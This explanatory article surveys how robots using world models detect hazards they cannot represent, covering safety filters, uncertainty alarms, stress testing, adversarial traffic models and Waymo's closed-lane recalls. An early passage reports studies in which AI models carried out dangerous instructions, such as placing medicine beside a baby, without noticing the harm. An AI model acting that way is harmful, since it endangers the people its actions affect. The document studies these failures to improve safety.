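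The scores in the first column may overstate how well the models recognise danger. Chang and colleagues asked the question only about dangerous instructions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The question also prompts the model to consider risk, which an ordinary instruction does not.

In 49% of the 1,224 harmful episodes, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 26%, the notes mentioned them without indicating any danger. The models wrote these notes after choosing their actions, so the notes are an incomplete record of why each model acted. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before acting made little difference. Harm occurred in 41.0% of episodes with this request and 39.5% without it. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings lowered the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%.

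In most episodes where Claude Fable 5.2 caused harm, it had identified a danger, but sometimes the wrong one. For example, it placed medicine next to a baby while keeping the arm from touching the baby. A world model that simulated only a collision would have shown no problem with this plan. Across all twelve models, poisoning was the hardest category, with harm in 61.1% of episodes.

Chang and colleagues also tested eight models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. The models almost never held still when they should have. Further training on harmless demonstrations raised one model's harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%, because it became better at carrying out dangerous instructions too.

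These results support asking about danger in a separate step and passing the answer to the planner, as Sosa Guzmán and colleagues do. Chang and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so how much of the gap it would close is unclear.

### Listing every danger or learning from experience

A VLM can also name too many hazards. Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Fool Me Twice* that long lists of hazards make robots avoid things that pose no threat to them. A wet floor, for example, may be dangerous for a robot on wheels but not for a drone. When they asked a VLM for hazards every four seconds during a 40-second drone flight, it named 30 to 40. Only one thing had pushed the drone off course, so fewer than 5% of the answers were correct.

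One robot waits until something disturbs it, then records how its movement differed from the plan and asks a vision-language model (VLM) what in the camera images could have caused this. If the answer is a fan, for example, the robot stores the fan's appearance and estimates how the disturbance changes with distance. When it later sees a similar fan, it plans a path around the affected area. With this method, the share of correct answers rose to between 66% and 86%, depending on the VLM.

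In simulated flights through a warehouse with fans, vents and windows, 81.8% of drones survived with this method, compared with 59.1% when a VLM listed hazards in advance and 40.9% with ordinary obstacle avoidance. Ravie and colleagues report 25 trials, but these percentages match 18, 13 and 9 survivors out of 22, so only five more drones survived with this method than with advance listing.

The evidence for needless detours is weaker. Successful flights averaged 29.3 metres with the new method and 34.0 metres with advance listing, but lengths varied widely within each group, and arrival times differed by less than half a second.

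The figure of less than 5% is also a poor guide to rare dangers, because it treats a named hazard as a mistake if it did not disturb the drone during one short flight. A warning about a floor that collapses once in 100 crossings would look like a false alarm 99 times.

Like replanning, learning from experience works only if the robot survives the first surprise. The drone may be able to keep flying after a gust from a fan. Ravie and colleagues also taught a wheeled robot to avoid blank surfaces that disrupted its position tracking. But a rescue robot that falls through a floor can't use what it learned from the fall.

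## What can a robot do about dangers its model cannot represent?

A vision-language model may identify rotten timber as a danger, but the planner can simulate that danger only if its world model can represent a rotten floor. Suppose the rescue robot's world model was trained only on concrete floors and assigns a collapse zero probability. The chance that all *K* rollouts miss the collapse is then (1 − 0)^K = 1, however large *K* is. Importance sampling doesn't help either. If engineers force a collapse into half the simulations, each simulated collapse gets a weight of 0/0.5 = 0 and adds nothing to the expected cost.

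Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities until events it rates at 1% happen about 1% of the time. It can move probability between outcomes the model already produces, but it can't add a new one. Ma and colleagues trace a model's failure to produce an outcome to missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong model structure.

A model can fail to represent a hazard even when it is visible to the camera. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a world model on a ball rolling through a simulated maze with one block at a random position. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The model compressed both scenes of a pair into almost identical numbers. A classifier trained to detect dangerous pushes from these numbers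 classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs.

The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder, which compresses them, had discarded it. Using a separate encoder trained only on whether pushes ended in contact, a classifier could tell the scenes apart in 86% of pairs. This remedy requires recorded collisions, as does training a driving model on accident footage.

Sometimes a robot's sensors do not detect the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking task in which an ordinary camera does not show temperature. Its remedies, which include training with data from additional sensors, made a robot arm safer but also more cautious.

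### Noticing unfamiliar ground

A robot can't list what its model lacks, but it can look for signs that the model is working outside its training data. One sign is disagreement among several models. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, train a group of small networks on the same data from different random starting points. Each predicts the next observation in compressed form, and the alarm signal is the variance of their predictions:

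u = Σ (prediction of network k − average prediction)² / (K − 1)

where *K* is now the number of networks. Suppose five networks predict how many centimetres a floor will sink under the robot. On concrete they all predict about 0, so *u* is close to zero. On timber, which none of them has seen, they might predict 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which gives *u* = 10.

Disagreement among the networks measures gaps in what they have learned, and randomness in outcomes has little effect on it. If a type of floor breaks at random half the time and the networks have trained on many examples of it, they all learn the same average, so disagreement stays low even though the floor is dangerous.

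Disagreement between a model's networks can stay low in unfamiliar conditions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model made up of several networks on a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they still agreed inside the patch, and a car that relied on their disagreement as a warning hit an obstacle.

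Another method is novelty detection with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to do this well for familiar inputs, so a large reconstruction error suggests a new one. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add this error to the planner's cost:

cost of a plan = distance of its predicted end state from the goal + w × Σ reconstruction error of each predicted state

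In simulated tasks with loose grains, rope and cloth, the planner ended closer to the goal with this term than without it. On cloth, the remaining distance fell from 9.2 to 5.4. But each task had only five test scenes, and its reported result uses the best of four values of *w*. With one of the other values, the result on grains was worse than with no novelty term. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, including harmless ones.

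Another weakness of the autoencoder is that it examines the *predicted* state, which may look ordinary even when the world model is outside its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a model trained without examples of a car entering a danger zone. When the simulated car drove in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. A detector that checked only how familiar the predicted states were let 44% of unsafe states pass as safe, compared with 5% for one that measured disagreement about the step from one state to the next.

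The robot can also measure *surprise*, the gap between the model's prediction and the next sensor observation. Cao and Bansal's surprise signal rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch, early enough for it to steer away from the obstacle. But like replanning, this method is too late if the floor breaks at the robot's first step.

Surprise is also ambiguous, because either the model or the sensor may be wrong. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, assume the sensor is wrong. Their driving agent ignores the sensors with the most surprising readings. With only one sensor, it rejects badly corrupted images and relies on the model's predictions until the images look normal again. This worked well when the researchers added glare or noise to the images. But if the surprising image shows a real hole in the road, the agent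 may discard its only evidence of the hole. The predictions can also drift further from reality the longer the agent relies on them.

### States with no way out

An alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to avoid the danger. In a simplified example, a robot is rolling towards a hole and can lower its speed by 1 metre per second at the start of each one-second step. Its *safety margin* is its distance to the edge, which becomes negative if it goes over. When the robot is 2 metres from the edge and moving at 3 metres per second, the margin is still positive. But even under full braking, it travels 2 metres in the first step and 1 in the second, so it ends up 1 metre past the edge.

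*Reachability analysis* finds such states in advance. For each state *s*, it calculates the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it does its best from then on:

V(s) = min { margin in s, max over actions a of V(next state after a) }

The robot has a value of −1 when it is 2 metres from the edge, and a value of 1 when it is 4 metres away at the same speed. States with a negative value form the *unsafe set*, from which the robot can no longer avoid failure.

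A *safety filter* uses these values to check each action that the planner proposes. Suppose the robot is 4 metres from the edge, moving towards it at 3 metres per second, and the planner proposes holding that speed. The next state would be 1 metre from the edge, with a value of −2, so the filter brakes instead. Braking leaves the robot 2 metres from the edge at 2 metres per second, a state with a value of 1. The planner keeps control as long as the next state's value is safely above zero.

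### Reachability inside a world model

The classical method needs a formula for the margin and an accurate model of motion, and nobody has either for an open bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both with learned parts. People label recorded images as failed or not failed, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin. A world model predicts the next state in compressed form. Reinforcement learning then estimates the values and the best evasive action entirely from simulated futures.

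In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A control program trained with a penalty for toppling blocks still toppled them in 36% of 50 runs. Adding the filter lowered the failure rate to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. A different filter, which estimated the probability of failure, lowered the rate to 28% with a loose threshold and 22% with a strict one, but with the strict threshold the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

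The researchers also tested a real arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. When they deliberately trained its control program on a bad grasp, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter did not worsen the performance of a well-trained program, which dropped one sweet in 15 lifts with or without it.

The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the new bags as similar objects but could not predict how they would move. They say the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. They recorded 150 spills for the Skittles.

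The method can also miss rare disasters because it averages the values of the possible next states. If a floor holds 99 times in 100, with a value of 1 when it holds and −1 when it breaks, the average is 0.98. The filter took over at 0.3 in the Skittles tests, so with that threshold it would let the robot cross. Nakamura and colleagues mention CVaR as a more cautious option, but CVaR over the worst 5% would give 0.6, which is still above the threshold.

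### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

UNISafe, the filter by Seo and colleagues, extends this method to dangers that the training data lack. It changes the margin to

min { learned margin, κ × (ε − u) }

where *u* is the disagreement among the networks, ε is the alarm threshold and κ is a positive constant. When disagreement exceeds the threshold, the margin becomes negative, so the filter treats the unfamiliar prediction as a failure. The unsafe set then also includes the states from which the robot can no longer avoid entering unfamiliar territory. To keep chance out of the signal, UNISafe measures the spread of all the networks' predictions together and subtracts the average spread that each network predicts by itself.

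The main hardware test used Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without collapsing it. A tower can fall in far more ways than anyone can record. The training data consisted of 720 attempts by a robot arm, 90 of which failed. The researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the earlier filter by Nakamura and colleagues, and in 8% with UNISafe. Because every replayed sequence had originally caused a collapse, the test does not show how often UNISafe would interrupt good play.

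A simulated task gives a better idea of that drawback. A robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row is for a version of UNISafe that did not distinguish ignorance from chance.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
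| Earlier filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, ignorance and chance combined | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe helps most when failures are scarce in the training data. In a simulated driving task with only 1,000 safe recordings for training, its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 84%, while the earlier filter did no better than guessing. After the researchers added 500 recordings of random driving, many of which entered the danger zone, both filters reached 97%.

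### Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold must be low enough to catch danger but not so low that the robot constantly stops. UNISafe sets it by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that takes a threshold from ranked examples. For Jenga, the researchers used 30 recordings held out from training. They scored each recording by the level of disagreement that only 10% of its steps exceeded, then used the 28th smallest score as the threshold.

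If a new recording comes from the same source as those 30, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 28 in 31 chance, about 90%, of staying within the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar dangers the alarm will catch, because the calculation uses no examples of them.

Engineers can calibrate a safety filter on dangerous actions. Mootz and colleagues took 598 hazardous pushes from their maze, used a classifier to score each one for danger, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. The filter refuses any push that scores at or above the threshold, so a new hazardous push of the same kind has at most a 2% chance of getting through.

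The filter that used the world model's own compressed state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, which was within the guaranteed limit, but it accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block that the model's encoder had dropped. The average stayed low because most hazards in the maze involved walls, which the filter handled well.

Stricter guarantees require more recorded hazards. To limit the chance of missing a hazard to 1 in 1,000, this method needs at least 999 of them. The limit also applies to each hazard separately. If a planner proposes 50 independent hazards over a mission and the filter has a 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

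All these calculations assume *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new case with any of the calibration cases would not change the odds. Calibrating a rescue robot on concrete and then sending it onto timber violates this assumption. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can violate it too, because its evasive actions may lead to situations absent from the calibration recordings.

One safety filter adjusts its alarm during operation. It considers every state within a certain distance of the model's prediction and acts on the worst one. The distance grows when recent predictions have been wrong more often than a target rate, and shrinks when they have been accurate. In a hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin while the model received images two-thirds of a second late. The filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival filter.

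The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. With the hardware settings, it gives 75% confidence that the prediction error stays within the allowed distance in at least 55% of steps, minus an allowance that shrinks over longer runs. The guarantee does not cover accidents, and it still depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs.

### When stopping is not safe

Once an alarm goes off, the robot needs something safe to do. Ma and colleagues list five responses: act as planned, revise the plan, gather more information, wait, or give up the task. On the rescue floor, the robot could cross, take the detour, tap the boards, wait while an operator looks at the images, or turn back. The best response depends partly on what caused the alarm. Tapping can reveal a weak board, but it won't help if the model has no way to represent weak boards.

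If even UNISafe's evasive action leads to an unfamiliar prediction, the robot halts and asks a person for help. In the Jenga tests, images very different from the training data triggered a halt, but a moderate change in the target block's colour did not. Halting usually doesn't make matters worse for an arm bolted to a table.

A walking robot often can't stop safely as soon as an alarm goes off. Ma and colleagues describe a humanoid carrying a load over ground with uncertain friction. It can take the step, choose another route, or probe the ground with its foot. Waiting is safe only after the robot has stabilised itself, and because the load changes how it must balance, it may first have to adjust its support. It must also keep its balance while abandoning a step. If the alarm goes off when one foot is in the air, freezing could cause the fall the alarm was meant to prevent, and putting the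 foot down may be safer even on doubtful ground.

A fallback action must lead to a state where the robot can remain without failing. Mootz and colleagues could check this for their ball, which came to rest and touched nothing afterwards in all 2,500 simulated runs they examined. For a loaded humanoid, engineers would need to check the fallback from every phase of a step, with different loads and on different surfaces. Ma and colleagues offer the humanoid as an illustration and have not tested it.

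### What protection costs

How many safe actions a filter must refuse to stop every hazard depends on how well its input separates safe actions from dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues measure this by sorting recorded pushes into groups with similar states and actions. To stop every hazard, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse every group that contains one. With the world model's compressed state, about 96% of the safe pushes shared a group with a hazard, compared with about 45% with the separate safety encoder.

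Trained classifiers can make finer distinctions than these groups, but the difference remained when the researchers ran the planner with each filter. The table shows how often the ball reached the goal in the 109 episodes where this was possible, and what share of all 150 episodes ended in contact.

| Filter's input | Reached the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 37% | 11% |
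| World model's compressed state | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model retrained with safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder prevented most of the contacts without reducing the number of goals reached, so protection doesn't have to make a robot less useful. However, the encoder allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters, and the results come from one simulated maze.

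In other cases, avoiding failure conflicts with finishing the task. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Their own filter finished the task more often but also failed somewhat more often. They argue that an unfinished task is less bad than a failure because the robot can try again.

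In the block-pulling tests, the version that combined ignorance and chance had 2 percentage points fewer failures than standard UNISafe but 20 points more unfinished runs. If those rates are accurate, the extra caution is worthwhile only when a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task. Toppling a toy block probably isn't that bad, but losing the only rescue robot would be.

None of these filters guarantees that a robot will be safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that errors can enter through the world model, the failure classifier and the learned values, and that nobody has worked out how these errors combine. The 2% limit proved by Mootz and colleagues is firmer, but it depends on several conditions, including that the fallback works from every recoverable state and that the hazards in use resemble those used for calibration. Their own planner test did not ensure this resemblance,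 because they had calibrated on random pushes and the planner chose its own.

The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A floor that breaks once in 100 crossings fits this assumption only if the state includes whatever makes it break, such as a hidden crack. If the robot's sensors can't detect the crack, the filter must produce the same output for the sound floor and the cracked one.

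## How are rare failures found in training and testing?

A robot whose sensors can't detect a hidden crack may cross hundreds of floors before one gives way. Until then, its test record looks the same as a safe robot's. Engineers need to know how much a clean record proves and how to find failures without waiting for them to happen by chance.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gives the chance that a planner's rollouts all miss a disaster. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

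(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A robot that falls through the floor in one run out of 1,000 would pass the same test 74% of the time.

One failure in the 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 170 more runs without a failure to bring it back to 1%.

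The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, so a bound from 300 concrete floors does not cover timber ones. It also assumes that the tests are independent. Crossing the same floor 300 times in one afternoon is closer to one test than to 300. If engineers update the software, the earlier results no longer apply unless they can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

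### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures directly. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending mid-air collisions. A search program chooses everything that chance would normally decide in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the pilots' reactions. It adds the logarithm of each chosen event's probability to a score, and subtracts a large penalty if the simulation ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring sequence of events is the most probable one that ends in a failure.

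Suppose the rescue robot falls if there is a severe aftershock, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or if its foot sensor gives three wrong readings in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The aftershock scores ln 0.0001 = −9.2. The three wrong readings have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 and score 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9. The search should return the wrong readings because their score is higher, so the engineers know to repair the foot sensor first.

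The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the risk. If a search returns a failure sequence with a probability of 0.1%, but 50 other failure sequences each have a probability of 0.05%, the others add up to 2.5%. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because the program may have looked in the wrong places.

### Making dangerous encounters more frequent

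To estimate a failure rate, testers can stage dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards by importance sampling. Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously on one drive in 1,000, and a driverless car crashes in one cut-in out of ten. The true rate is one crash in 10,000 drives. If testers stage a cut-in on half of 200 drives, they can expect ten crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimated rate is

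10 × 0.002 / 200 = 0.0001,

which is correct, after 200 drives instead of many thousands.

Feng and colleagues (2023) used data on how people drive to train simulated vehicles to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Such a program learns nothing from the uneventful moments that make up most of traffic, so they cut those from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that this produced the same evidence 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary driving. Ma and colleagues cite the work when they argue that testers should choose informative scenarios instead of relying on random exposure.

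Later testing methods, such as DiffTilt and the one by Delecki and colleagues, have kept the idea and changed how they choose the tests.

As in planning, reweighting can't correct a wrong estimate of how often the dangerous encounters happen.

### Staging scenes with a generative model

To test a car on a flooded street in a conventional simulator, engineers first have to build the street and the water. A generative world model can produce the scene from a description. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced such a model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates matching camera and laser-scanner data. Engineers can use it to run the driving software in scenes that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

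The car's response to a staged scene is informative only if the scene behaves like a real one. Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can hide physical errors, such as water that looks right but is too shallow or too easy to drive through.

They also say that the value of a simulated test depends on how independent the simulator is of the system under test, and on whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones. Suppose engineers train a planner's world model and their test simulator on the same crash-free recordings. If both models wrongly learn that pedestrians always stop at the kerb, the car can pass the test because the simulator never shows it a pedestrian who steps into the road.

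### Turning a traffic model into an opponent

Many driving planners include a learned model of how other road users move. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) use this model to create encounters meant to make the planner fail, then train the planner on them. They call the method *Adversarial World Modeling*.

The traffic model builds each vehicle's path from a fixed vocabulary of short movements learned from real driving. Nie and colleagues add a switch that marks each vehicle as background traffic or an attacker. An attacker chooses from the same movements, but training makes it more likely to pick ones that cause problems for the planner. When every switch is set to background, the model behaves like the original.

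The program first runs the scene with ordinary traffic to choose the attackers. It scores each vehicle for threat, for example by how close it comes to the planner's car or whether it cuts in, and deducts points for impossible motion, leaving the road or hitting fixed objects. It selects one main attacker and adds a second only if another small network predicts that the second will make things worse for the planner.

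When two vehicles attack together, the program measures how much each contributed by replaying the scene with one attacker switched back to background traffic and comparing the planner's scores. Suppose the planner scores 0.9 with no attackers, 0.8 with only the second, 0.7 with only the first and 0.6 with both. Removing the first attacker then raises the score by 0.2, removing the second by 0.1 and removing both by 0.3. Each attacker's reward combines its own contribution with the joint one, so a vehicle that is harmless alone but blocks the escape route is still rewarded.

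Nie and colleagues then freeze the opponent and train the planner. A planner can't learn much from attacks that can't be escaped, so they train on *regret*, which is the original planner's score in an attack minus the new planner's score in the same attack. If both planners crash, the regret is about zero.

Training uses CVaR to give extra weight to the attack with the highest regret. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 90% to the single attacker and 10% to the two-vehicle attack, which has the higher regret. With CVaR over the worst 20%, the two-vehicle attack gets half the weight instead of a tenth. Other terms penalize the planner if it drives worse in ordinary traffic or drifts far from its original behaviour there, and still others stop it from dodging attackers by driving off the road.

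### Results and the cost to ordinary driving

The table compares the original planner, Plan-R1, with the retrained version and with PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules. nuPlan is a benchmark of recorded driving scenes replayed in a simulator, and InterPlan focuses on difficult interactions. Scores run from 0 to 100. In the "reactive" tests, the other vehicles respond to the planner's car instead of following their recorded paths.

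| Test | Plan-R1 | Retrained | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes | 77.45 | 80.05 | 65.08 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, reactive | 77.20 | 78.48 | 75.19 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, reactive | 90.04 | 90.71 | 91.64 |
| InterPlan, full | 56.64 | 58.74 | 69.64 |
| InterPlan10 | 40.95 | 45.92 | 41.81 |
| InterPlan, rare situations | 34.89 | 40.70 | 45.93 |

Adversarial training helped most in the rare situations, as intended. On random nuPlan scenes with recorded traffic, the score changed by only 0.01. The rule-based planner still did better on the full InterPlan benchmark and on its rare situations.

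Emphasizing the worst regrets was important. When Nie and colleagues trained on the average regret instead, the score on hard nuPlan scenes was 76.80, slightly below the original planner's.

Without the protection for ordinary driving, the score on hard scenes was about the same (80.20), but the score on random reactive scenes fell to 88.60, 1.4 points below the original planner's.

Even with the protection, the retrained planner's caution reduced its progress and comfort. Nie and colleagues ran both planners through the hard scenes with the learned traffic model set to ordinary behaviour. The retrained planner scored better on collisions (93.4 against 89.2) but worse on progress (83.6 against 87.9) and comfort (95.2 against 99.3). Its overall score was still higher because the benchmark's formula gives more weight to the avoided collisions than to the lost progress.

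They also tested seven planners against the opponent, including some it had not trained against. It lowered every planner's overall score, and the average fell from 70.2 to 67.5. Most of the loss came from slower progress and smaller safety gaps. No planner's collision score fell by more than two points, and two rose slightly. The opponent is therefore better at crowding a car than at causing catastrophes. Nie and colleagues found that more aggressive searches caused more disruption but made the traffic less realistic.

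The probabilities that the program gives its attacks are training weights, so a planner's results against this opponent can't be converted into a crash rate, as they can be in accelerated testing. The opponent can attack only by controlling how other road users move, so it can't flood a lane or put cones across it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover every scenario and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

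### Measuring foresight and decisions separately

An overall driving score may not show whether a robot foresaw a danger or was just moving slowly enough to survive it. Ma and colleagues suggest several measures that separate these cases, but they don't give formulas. *Critical-branch recall* would naturally be the share of dangerous futures in a test that appear among the model's predictions. *Decision-change recall* would be the share of cases calling for a different action in which the robot does act differently. They would also weigh *unsafe acceptance* (going ahead when the robot should not) against *unnecessary deferral* (stopping or waiting for no good reason).

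Suppose a team tests a rescue robot on 1,000 floors, 100 of which are too weak to cross. The world model predicts a collapse on 90 of the weak floors, but the planner takes the detour on only 60 of the 100. Critical-branch recall is 90% and decision-change recall is 60%, so the team should work on the planner before the world model.

In real buildings only one floor in 100 is weak, so the team has to convert the results to that rate. The table shows the converted results for 10,000 crossings, where a lost robot counts as 10,000 minutes and a needless detour as 10.

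| Robot | Robots lost | Needless detours | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids 60% of weak floors and 5% of sound ones | 40 | 495 | 404,950 |
| Avoids 95% of weak floors and 20% of sound ones | 5 | 1,980 | 69,800 |
| Always takes the detour | 0 | 9,900 | 99,000 |

The first robot raises few false alarms but does much worse than a robot that makes no predictions and always takes the detour. The second is worth using even though it avoids one in five sound floors. If losing a robot counted as only 100 minutes, the first would be the best of the three.

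Ma and colleagues add that a good test should change details that don't matter as well as ones that do. A robot that takes the detour when a board sags should not take it when only the wallpaper changes. They would compare models only with equal information and computing time, since a model that runs 300 rollouts will predict more outcomes than one that runs eight.

All these measures share a limit, because their totals include only the dangers that the testers thought of.

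### Waymo and the closed lanes

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. California barred them from its freeways in November.

The two facts are compatible. Injury crashes are common enough to count over such a distance, so the 82% is informative about everyday driving, but a weakness in a rare situation barely changes an average over all miles. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs past a closed lane, and on those miles the car is 1,000 times as likely to injure someone as a human driver is on an average mile. Fixing the problem completely would raise the company's figure only from 82% to 83%.

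Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six cases in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. It also lists seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Twelve of these 13 cases happened on two days. The cars run the same software, so if one car mishandles a layout, the next is likely to as well. For the same reason, 1,000 cars safely passing one well-marked closure are closer to a single test than to 1,000. The number of different closures is therefore a better measure of experience with this danger than the number of miles driven.

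The filing gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better recognition would not fix the second fault, because the problem there is how the software weighs one danger against another.

In two other recalls, cars responded badly to something they had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus was still signalling them to wait. A test of recognition alone could have missed both faults.

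Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The next entries in its later filing are from October. Even if the 98 days in between had no entries, and each day counts as an independent test, that record would rule out only rates above about 3% per day, or about 11 days with an entry per year.

Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), citing the filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, and that a few days later three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, before the update, but the filing gives 9 November. In a separate incident, a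 car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

California's order took effect on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description may be fair as a share of its miles, but the same kind of error returned after two software updates, which suggests that the repairs covered only some closures.

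Waymo says that none of the 11 entries in October and November led to a collision or injury. By the calculation for clean records, 11 entries without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. If the entries were not independent, the record rules out even less. The department acted without waiting for an injury. Construction workers were in the closed lanes, so each entry was a near miss of a kind that does not appear in injury statistics.

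On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of the month, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, but it has not published a numerical standard for reliability. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to test them on about 3,000 different closures without any entries. Simulation could supply many of these closures, provided they vary as real ones do.
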